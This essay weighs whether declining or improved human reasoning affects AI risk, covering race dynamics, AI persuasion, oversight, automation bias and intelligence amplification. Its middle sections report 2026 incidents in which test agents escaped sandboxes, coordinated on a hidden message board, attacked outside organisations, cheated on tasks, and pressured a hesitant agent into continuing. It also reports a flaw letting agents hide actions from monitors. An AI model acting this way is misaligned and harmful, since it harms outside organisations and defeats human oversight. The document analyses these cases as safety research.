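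Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls this the "operational excellence" theory. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, and companies can make the risks worse by doing their work badly. But he doubts that good procedures and moderate caution will be enough for much more powerful AI, and he complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts they will be enough without arguing for it. Amodei also has a commercial reason to believe that a careful company can build such systems safely. The disagreement is over whether the technical problem can be solved in time, which better judgement alone can't guarantee.

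The reply also applies to far more than AI. People choose to build every dam, so by this reasoning every dam that bursts is a failure of human judgement, even if the engineers followed the best science of their day. That may be true in a sense, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to spend money on training engineers or on studying concrete.

No single person makes the choice, either. Suppose two companies can each work carefully or hurry. If both are careful, each gains 3. If both hurry, each gains only 1 because of accidents and lost trust. If only one hurries, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing. Whatever its rival does, a company gains one more by hurrying (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). So both hurry, and each gains 1 instead of the 3 it would have gained if both had been careful.

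Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Tegmark, following the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, blames bad equilibria for climate change, overfishing and several close calls with nuclear war. Neither company in the example has reasoned badly about its own interests. If a law took 2 from any company that hurried, each would do better by being careful, whatever its rival did, even if nobody's reasoning improved.

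Amodei's essays show how strongly competition can shape a judgement. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because other companies or authoritarian countries would continue. By September, he had concluded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow down and should coordinate to do so. He gave two reasons, both about what AI can do: AI had begun to speed up AI development, and a large group of AI agents had attacked another company during a test. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

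### When AI changes people's judgement

AI can change what people believe, so as it becomes more capable, it may also change how well they judge. The gap version leaves out this possibility because it treats human judgement and AI capability as separate quantities.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, gives some idea of how large this influence could become. In experiments by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. People can be persuaded without being misled, and giving to a charity may do more good than keeping the money. But the results mean that whoever controls such a system, or an AI system with aims of its own, could influence voters, officials or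 even the engineers who are supposed to check it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence without anyone deceiving them. Governments depend on citizens to pay taxes, work and serve as soldiers, and companies depend on workers and customers. This dependence gives ordinary people some power even when voting or regulation works badly. If AI did most of the work, a government could raise its revenue from AI companies and would have less reason to listen to its citizens, much as rulers with large oil revenues can ignore taxpayers. Companies could use their profits to lobby for laws that favour more automation, which would weaken people's position further.

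Each step could look sensible to the person who takes it. A manager who replaces ten clerks with a cheaper and more accurate system has judged correctly by the standards of her job, and so has a minister who welcomes the extra tax revenue. The harm would come from the combined effect of millions of such decisions, and it could happen even if no AI disobeyed anyone.

Amodei shares part of this concern. He argues that democracy depends on the economy needing the whole population, and worries that the social contract could stop working if that changes. The hypothesis is hard to test because no country has automated that much. People could also use their votes to protect their position before they lose it. But if the hypothesis is right, AI capability would itself worsen the public's judgement, and that worse judgement would be one reason people fail to control AI.

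### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents that companies were testing entered the systems of outside organisations. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the commentator Alberto Romero asks whether such incidents show an uncontrollable technology or "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence". He considers the answer irrelevant to his point about politics, but it matters here because each side of the argument should be able to explain what happened.

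In the most serious case, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their closed environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated separately and found that roughly 700 agents attacked the company directly over six days, while about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

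OpenAI's staff made several mistakes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and had unauthorised internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in July did not know about the board or understand its significance, and the tests resumed. OpenAI ran them with weaker safeguards than it uses for the public, to see what the models could do. The company now says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

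The choice of tasks also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test, and the agents had no safe way to give up. These problems made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved problem was therefore

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) = 47 times

as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved before. Setting an impossible task was a human decision, but a person stuck on an impossible exam question doesn't usually break into another company to look for the answer.

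The agents showed considerable skill in the incident. They found previously unknown security flaws, divided the work among themselves and continued for days. OpenAI says that no human directed these actions. It also found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during an earlier training run, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. This may have made the later behaviour more likely. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report says the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (training an AI to act as its developers intend) as of security.

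The agents also judged badly. Many already had the answer to their task but kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the scoring program would check how they had found it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did nothing for their scores. One agent paused after noting that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, but another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent gave in, much as a nervous junior employee might give in to a colleague.

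After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Human error played a larger part in these incidents. A misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the models with internet access, although their instructions said they had none. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls this "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. Anthropic was judging its own conduct, and its account makes its models look better than OpenAI's.

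| | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Anthropic's models and three organisations |
|---|---|---|
| What people chose | Tests with reduced safeguards | Tests without the usual safeguards |
| What people got wrong | Warning signs did not reach the leaders in charge | Internet access was open by mistake |
| Skill the attack required | High: unknown flaws and large-scale cooperation | Moderate: basic methods against weak security |
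| What the AI did when the target seemed real | Some agents doubted that they had permission but went on | One model went on, one convinced itself that the target was fake, and one stopped |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes treating such incidents as a chain of causes, as investigators do after accidents in other industries. Breaking any necessary link prevents the harm. Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked what its models did, so the decision to test without them was a necessary link. The models' capability was another, because an AI system from 2023 with the same open connection could have done very little. Amodei points out that the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or carry out cyberattacks.

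The incidents required both human mistakes and AI agents able to exploit them, so it makes no sense to ask which did most of the harm, though we can ask which has changed. Companies have probably always misconfigured some tests and overlooked some warnings, but agents that can exploit such mistakes are new. The incidents therefore fit the gap version much better than the decline version. Nothing in the companies' accounts suggests that their staff reason less well than engineers did 20 years ago.

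In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This time, people had intentionally given the model internet access, and they had again removed its usual safeguards against hacking.

Amodei thinks that if the agents at Hugging Face had been more capable but no better behaved, they could have caused catastrophic damage. He also thinks that within six to twelve months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet. The forecast is speculative, but the comparison is useful because it keeps the human errors the same and changes only the agents' capability.

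The models' own judgement matters as well. In Anthropic's three incidents, the oldest model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then rejected the idea, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. It took that date as proof that the scene was staged. The newest model concluded that its target was real and stopped without anyone telling it to. If later models reliably did the same, human mistakes would do less harm. But Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases, and OpenAI's agents, which were also among the most capable of their time, did not stop.

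## Whose reasoning does managing AI risk depend on?

Managing AI risk depends most directly on the fairly small number of people who build, test and regulate AI systems, and less directly on everyone else. Studies of the general public's average test scores are poor evidence about this smaller group, because employers and voters don't choose people at random.

| Group | What it decides | What that takes | Do population averages tell us much? |
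|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' staff and boards | What to train, how to test it, when to release it or stop | Technical skill, judging unclear evidence, acting on bad news | Very little, because companies recruit worldwide from the most able |
| Evaluators and human overseers | Whether a system is safe enough, and whether to accept a particular output | Knowledge of the task, attention, time to check | Little for specialists, more for ordinary staff who check AI at work |
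| Legislators and regulators | What companies must do, and who may stop them | Weighing conflicting aims, judging expert advice | Little |
| Voters and users | Who governs, and which AI products succeed | Reading, checking claims, knowing when to doubt an answer | A fair amount |

### Averages and extremes

A small fall in the average can greatly reduce the number of very high scorers. If scores follow the normal curve and the average drops from 100 to 97, a score of 130 is no longer 2 standard deviations above the average but

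(130 − 97) / 15 = 2.2.

If the average score falls by three points, the share of people above 130 drops from 2.3% to 1.4%. A score of 145 moves from 3 to 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the share of people above it roughly halves, from 0.135% to 0.069%. Among 100 million workers, that is a drop from 135,000 people to 69,000. If AI safety depended on people who score that high, the decline could matter a great deal.

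But the calculation assumes that everyone's score falls by the same amount, and the evidence suggests otherwise. In the American study by Platt and colleagues, the ablest adolescents gained while the least able lost ground, and in PISA the best students' science scores held steady over a decade. Changes like these widen the spread. If the average fell to 97 while the standard deviation grew from 15 to 16, a score of 145 would be

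(145 − 97) / 16 = 3

standard deviations above the average, exactly as before, and the share of people above it would not change at all.

Companies need people with training as well as ability, and the world now trains far more people than it did in 2000. UNESCO, the UN education agency, counted about 100 million students in higher education that year and 264 million in 2023. If 0.135% of a population of a billion have an IQ above 145, and a fifth of those people reach university, there will be 270,000 highly able graduates. If the share above 145 halved but three-fifths of them reached university, there would be about 410,000. More university places don't make anyone more able, but they allow able people to be trained who otherwise wouldn't be.

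An AI company needs perhaps a few thousand such people, so whom it can hire depends much more on its pay and reputation than on a slow change in the population's reasoning ability.

### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

OpenAI's leaders made several difficult decisions about safety in the three months after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. In August, they paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a system for good results) for two weeks on the latest models they intended to release, and they kept their largest planned run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

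On 1 September, OpenAI rated its model Astra "Critical" for hacking, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company judged its safeguards good enough and began releasing the model two days later. It paused training again that month after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

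OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to research from these choices, and estimates that monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work being monitored. OpenAI was also trying to regain the initiative from its rivals, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference.

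A company can reason perfectly well about its own interests and still release a dangerous model. Say that a delay would cost it $1 billion, and that releasing the model now carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $300 billion of damage, of which the company would bear $50 billion. The expected damage to everyone is

0.01 × 300 = $3 billion,

so delay is worth the cost. The company's own expected loss is only $0.5 billion, so it does better by going ahead. More intelligent executives would reach the same answer with greater confidence.

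Incentives can also favour caution. After the attack on Hugging Face, a second serious incident would have harmed OpenAI much more than a first. Jackson (2026) points out in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that investors had begun to react badly to talk of unsafe models. He expects some people to dismiss the shelving of Astra 6.1 as a publicity stunt, but thinks that many people who work on AI sincerely believe it is dangerous. We can't tell from the outside how much each motive contributed to the decision.

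What leaders knew explains more of the difference between July and September. In July, the leaders who let testing continue did not know about the agents' message board or did not grasp its importance. OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, so it did not watch every run in which a model could use tools. It has since widened the monitoring, and staff are now supposed to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm. By the time OpenAI's leaders had to decide about GPT-6.1 Astra, they had test results showing that it was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions.

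Their information was still incomplete. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests that gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat in 56% of the tests that simulated the original benchmark, and Astra never did. But less than four weeks after Astra's launch, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the model had carried out unauthorised attacks in its simulations. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the rate as 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Institute had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking, and Astra often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, so the figure doesn't predict how it behaves in ordinary use. The results do show that a model that never cheats in one set of tests can still behave badly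 in another.

OpenAI also had the authority to decide alone. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the government of Astra's delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its models outgrew its ability to control them, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision about GPT-6.1 Astra but shouldn't have been the one to make it, because a competitor could decide differently.

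Outside evaluators have some access to AI companies' systems but little power over the companies. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had resumed training three weeks before the evaluators published their findings.

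OpenAI's leaders became more cautious between July and September without becoming noticeably more or less intelligent, so a change in ability can't explain the shift. Judgement still mattered, since someone had to decide how much deception in a test was too much. But even with the same incentives, the board might have stopped the July tests if it had known about the message board. Without that information, a cleverer board would not have stopped them.

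### The people who check AI

A different problem for human overseers is that they may see everything they need and still accept a wrong answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of automation bias, overlooking a problem because the system hasn't flagged it and following the system's advice when it is wrong. A nurse makes the first kind of error by missing an infection because no alarm sounded, and the second by giving the wrong dose because a screen recommended it.

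Researchers can measure the second kind by asking people for an answer, showing them the system's advice, asking again, and counting how often they abandon a correct answer for the system's wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, discusses this method. In an experiment by Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images. AI advice improved their accuracy overall, but in 7% of cases they gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the errors worse.

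Training may not prevent people from believing bad advice from AI. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan a chatbot's advice on six medical cases. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered checking its output. One group received sound advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Diagnosis scores averaged about 85% in the first group and about 73% in the second. The experiment had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice in those three cases rather than believing bad advice.

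But the bias isn't universal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing tasks close to their normal work showed much less bias or none. Someone who earns a few cents per answer has little reason to check a machine's suggestion, so some of the published evidence may reflect low motivation more than a fixed flaw in human thinking.

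People can also trust a system too little. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes research by Megan Stevenson on judges in Kentucky, who changed their decisions when the state introduced a risk assessment tool and then gradually returned to their old habits. An overseer who ignores all advice avoids automation bias but gains nothing from the tool.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions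 for some police and border work.

As with group estimates, the second person helps most if the two make independent mistakes. If each would miss a false match 20% of the time, both would miss it only

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

of the time. But if both rely on the same confident score from the machine, they will tend to miss the same false matches, and the rate could stay close to 20%.

These rules do not yet apply. They were due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July, when the amendments came into force.

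Even when the rules apply, an overseer who knows about automation bias will still need time to check. If a system makes 100 decisions a day and each takes five minutes to verify, checking them all takes

100 × 5 = 500 minutes,

or more than eight hours. If only one decision in a hundred is wrong, most of that work will find nothing, and a busy employer will be tempted to cut it. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic institute in Germany, complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

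### When reviewers run out of time

Software companies show how this shortage develops. A colleague usually reviews a programmer's change before it becomes part of a product. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

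The number of changes grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The median length of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that people commented on fell from about 39% to 21%.

This looks like a decline in human care, but the total amount of careful review did not fall. Since there were 3.1 times as many changes, the number with a human comment rose by a factor of

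3.1 × 0.21 / 0.39 = 1.7.

There were 1.5 times as many reviewers as before, and each commented on about 10% more changes. In a study by He and colleagues, the typical reviewer likewise still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. We can see no loss of ability among the reviewers, but they had much more to review.

We don't yet know how much harm this did. The share of changes that engineers later had to undo stayed flat, which counts against a sudden collapse in quality, but small security flaws can go unnoticed for years. The company was also unusually keen on AI, so others may not see such a rapid increase.

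*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger set of 54,000 to 162,000 changes per quarter. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by about half from their early 2024 level, before AI agents commonly wrote code. The paper takes this as a sign of reduced attention. Comments also became rarer on changes with no detectable trace of AI, which is consistent with reviewers being overloaded generally and having less time for everything, although some AI use escapes detection.

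AI reviewers can take over some of the work of code review. But *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, did not find that AI review tools remove the difficulty of keeping up with reviews. Teams may turn to the tools because they are already overwhelmed, so the survey can't show whether the tools help. Amodei says AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies, so the people who check the code behind future AI systems could face the same shortage of time.

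### Legislators, regulators and expert advice

Legislators decide what AI companies must do and who can overrule those companies. Regulators turn those laws into detailed rules and enforce them. Both need to weigh safety against other aims, and since few of them are AI researchers, they also need to know which experts to believe.

Politicians are not a random sample of the population. Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues (2017) matched Swedish politicians to their military test results and found that they scored clearly above average. A small fall in the national average would therefore tell us little about the people in parliament. The advice politicians receive can change much faster than their abilities. In 1995, the US Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had produced reports on new technologies for more than 20 years. This left members of Congress with fewer people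 to explain new technologies to them.

Good advisers can also be wrong in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records. In late 2025, it asked how well the best AI system would do on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert predicted a score of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

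This result is less dramatic than it sounds. The set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them, as a reader noted beneath the post. However, the Institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other tests. Their forecasts for the end of 2026 may also prove too low. In a survey that began on 20 April, the Institute asked for the length of the longest software task that any AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The best figure at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so AI had nearly reached the median forecast with more than seven months left.

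The median expert in that survey gave a 50% chance that AI would manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate by 2030. At the UK AI Security Institute's doubling time of 4.2 months, going from 3.1 hours to 8 would take

4.2 × log₂(8 / 3.1) = 5.7 months.

The trend may slow, so the experts could still be right about 2030. But they have often guessed too low, and low intelligence doesn't explain why, since they are highly able people who think about AI for a living. They may expect progress to be steadier than it has been, or know from experience that most technologies disappoint. A legislator who follows the median expert may therefore prepare too late even if everyone involved reasons competently. One remedy is to write rules that take effect when AI reaches a certain level of ability, so nobody has to predict the year.

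### Voters and users

Averages matter most for the public, because everyone can vote and almost anyone can use AI. A decline would also be easier to see in the lower half of the distribution than at the top. If the average fell by three points, the share of people scoring below 85 would rise from 16% to 21%. The fall in reading probably matters more, since many voters learn about AI by reading, and weak readers will have more trouble checking what a chatbot tells them.

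The public expects slower AI progress than experts do. In the spring 2026 survey, the public's median forecast for eight-hour tasks was 2037, seven years later than the experts' and nine years later than the superforecasters'. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also reports that 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. While 58.3% of experts thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions, only 36.9% of the public agreed, and 39% thought people would get worse. These differences don't show that the public understands AI less well, because nobody knows yet who is right, and many experts have careers that depend on AI.

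Better understanding might not change much by itself. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that voters have little reason to study politics, because one vote almost never decides an election. That holds however well a voter reasons, so someone able to follow an argument about AI may still never take the time to do so.

It's also unclear how far governments do what the public wants. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) studied 1,779 policy questions in the United States and found that average citizens had almost no independent influence after accounting for the wishes of the rich and of organised groups. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine-tenths of those questions, so ordinary people often got what they wanted anyway. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill on the safety of large AI models, although several polls had found majority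 support for it. That support depended heavily on how pollsters described the bill. There is little evidence on whether a better understanding of AI leads to different laws.

Users can influence companies more quickly. Jackson notes that when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Each may have had a good reason to want the better product, but together they made it more expensive for a company to hold back a model that had failed its safety tests.

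## Would better human reasoning make AI safer?

Better reasoning would make AI safer if it improved people's judgement about AI more than their ability to build it. Raising intelligence might not have that effect, and the most discussed ways of raising it would take decades. Forecasting training, structured discussion and some AI tools work much faster, but hardly anyone has tested them on decisions about AI.

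### The case for smarter people

Some people who fear that AI could kill everyone hope to raise human intelligence first. They call this human intelligence amplification (HIA) and usually mean a large gain, such as 30 or 50 IQ points. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for it in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think the alignment problem has a solution, but that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only looks right. They compare these researchers to alchemists who believed they were learning to turn lead into gold. An alchemist could survive his mistake and learn from it, but a mistake about AI far more capable than people might kill everyone.

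Yudkowsky and Soares see little hope in asking AI to solve the problem instead. They argue that an AI capable of solving it would also be capable enough to be dangerous, and that researchers could not check its answer. Enhanced people, by contrast, would have much the same emotions and motives as everyone else. Researchers somewhat smarter than Albert Einstein might notice when they were rationalising and stop being systematically overconfident.

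More intelligent people might also be better at holding back from building dangerous AI. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), tsvibt, a blogger who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), argues that even most leaders of AI research don't want everyone to die, so they would stop if they understood the danger. Developers would also find warnings harder to dismiss if they came from many people who were clearly more capable than they are. And if a more inventive society could cure diseases without advanced AI, it would have less reason to risk building it.

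The blogger also offers a "reversal test". If making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk from AI, and today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, then making people more intelligent probably would reduce the risk. But making people less intelligent might reduce it too, because a population unable to do the mathematics behind AI would face no risk from it, at least until its descendants could build it.

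### The case against

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, the same blogger collects opposing arguments, though he does not believe all of them. The main one is that more able people would also build dangerous AI sooner. AI companies offer money and status, and warnings have not stopped able people from joining them. AI capability research also benefits from extra staff, because many teams can run experiments at once and combine their discoveries. But researchers who study how to control future systems can't yet experiment on them, and must understand many known obstacles before they can make progress.

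Regulation might gain even less from better reasoning, because it depends on explaining the danger, negotiating and waiting for politicians to pay attention. Cleverer newcomers to AI research would not make older politicians act much faster.

Enhancement may also come too late. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the possible gains from embryo selection in *Superintelligence* (2014). Doctors would test several embryos from the same couple, and the parents would choose the one with the highest predicted intelligence. His figures imply that the relevant genetic differences between a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of about 7.5 IQ points. The highest of ten random values from a normal curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos gains

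1.54 × 7.5 = 11.5 points.

Choosing from 100 embryos gains only 18.8 points. Both figures assume doctors know the effects of all the common genetic variants involved. If their predictions captured a quarter of the variation, the correlation between predicted and actual values would be 0.5, and the gains would be about half as large.

A gain of 30 points or more would require several rounds of selection, with laboratories turning stem cells from each round's best embryos into eggs and sperm for the next. Bostrom adds that an enhanced child would take at least 20 years to become fully productive. In a discussion below *HIA and X-risk part 2*, the blogger guesses that with several hundred million dollars, researchers might develop a strong method within five to ten years. If they started in 2026, the first people to benefit would begin serious work between about 2051 and 2056. Brain implants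 for adults could in theory be faster, but they are more speculative.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhancing human intelligence would be too slow to work while AI development continues. They say governments would have to shut down the leading AI companies first. Their plan therefore leaves one of the hardest decisions, whether to stop AI development, to people no more intelligent than today's.

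### What decides between them

Whether enhancement helps depends partly on how much it speeds up each kind of research. Suppose that at today's pace dangerous AI is 20 years away and a reliable way to control it is 30. If more able researchers double the speed of both, AI arrives in 10 years and the solution in 15, which is still too late. If they double the speed of AI development but quadruple that of safety research, the solution arrives in

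30 / 4 = 7.5 years,

in time for the AI. In this example, enhancement has to speed up safety research more than 1.5 times as much as AI development, because 30 / 20 = 1.5.

Bostrom tentatively expects better human reasoning to help safety research more than AI development. He thinks developers can improve AI largely by trial and error, while controlling a far more capable system requires foresight, because people can't safely learn from failures. He contrasts this with learning to avoid war, which may need generations of experience that no amount of intelligence could replace. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz 2017), a map of the book's arguments, traces both sides of the dispute to the same principle, that people should speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. The two sides disagree about whether enhancing human reasoning is protective or dangerous.

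Bostrom's view of safety research has become less accurate since 2014. Researchers now learn a lot from experiments on real systems that cheat or exceed their instructions, so the field also benefits from ordinary staff, time and computing power. His argument still applies to any failure that would be irreversible the first time it happened.

A reader commenting on *HIA and X-risk part 2* questions whether intelligence is what people lack. The reader estimates that millions of people have an IQ above 145 (at first 11 million, which other readers thought too high), yet almost none of them work on the risks of AI. This suggests that deciding what is worth working on takes something besides intelligence. The blogger replies that such judgement needs both high intelligence and other, rarer traits, so raising intelligence would still help people who already had those traits.

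### Intelligence and bias

Psychologists have tested part of this disagreement by asking whether intelligent people are less biased. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, the review by Stanovich and colleagues, describes an experiment with American students. One group read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in another vehicle, and 78% wanted the United States to ban it. Another group read the same figures about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students with above-average test scores for the group were just as biased as the rest.

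The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* also lists framing, anchoring (relying too much on the first number one hears) and ignoring base rates as largely independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version of a problem. Most of the studies behind this finding used university students, whose intelligence scores vary less than those of the whole population, so they may underestimate how much intelligence helps.

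More intelligent people are better at setting their opinions aside when the instructions tell them to. For example, they are better at accepting that "cigarettes are good for the health" follows logically from the premises that everything people smoke is good for the health and that people smoke cigarettes. They seem able to overcome the bias but, without that instruction, don't notice that they need to. If so, a reviewer at an AI company might gain more from a rule requiring her to write down the best case against a release than from a higher IQ.

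Dan Kahan and colleagues (2017) went further and suggested that skill with numbers could make political bias worse. They gave 1,111 Americans a table of results to interpret. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example of this kind of task. Among cities with gun control, crime rose in 223 and fell in 75. Among cities without it, crime rose in 107 and fell in 21. Many people notice that 223 is more than 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime. But the correct comparison is between

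223 / (223 + 75) = 75% and 107 / (107 + 21) = 84%,

so crime rose less often in the cities with gun control.

Kahan and colleagues gave people the same numbers, presented as data about either a skin cream or gun control. When the numbers were about skin cream, people with better numerical skills did better whatever the right answer was. When they were about gun control, people did better if the right answer suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among those with weak numerical skills and about 45 among those with strong skills. The researchers called this "motivated numeracy". They argue that people accept a wrong first impression if they like it, and that numerate people use their skill to correct only the impressions they dislike.

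Later studies have mostly confirmed the political bias but not the claim that numerical skill makes it worse. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) tested 746 Western Europeans with data on immigration and found no extra polarisation among the most numerate. A large replication in Sweden by Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) did not find the original pattern either. The best test for Americans is *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023). It used a nationally representative sample and five contentious issues, and found that people with better numerical skills were more accurate whether or not the right answer suited their politics.

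The dispute isn't completely settled. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* found that numerate people made smaller errors overall but leaned towards their own side as much as others did, and suggests that the effect may depend on circumstances. In *Getting the Most Out of Replication Studies*, Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, questioned how other researchers judged one earlier failure to replicate his result. Overall, though, the evidence is against the idea that greater skill makes people more biased. More able people seem to make fewer mistakes with data but are about as likely to favour their own side, so raising intelligence would solve only part of the problem.

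### Intelligence and cooperation

The evidence on cooperation is more favourable to enhancement. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) gave people a Raven's matrices test and divided them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups, without telling them how they had been divided. The members of each group then played games for money with each other. The main game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which works like the earlier example of two AI companies, where cooperating is like being careful and betraying the other player is like hurrying. After each round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play again, so a match lasted four rounds on average.

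Hurrying always paid in that example, but repetition can change this. Over four rounds, two companies that stay careful gain 4 × 3 = 12 each. If one hurries from the start and its rival then hurries too, the first gains only

4 + 3 × 1 = 7.

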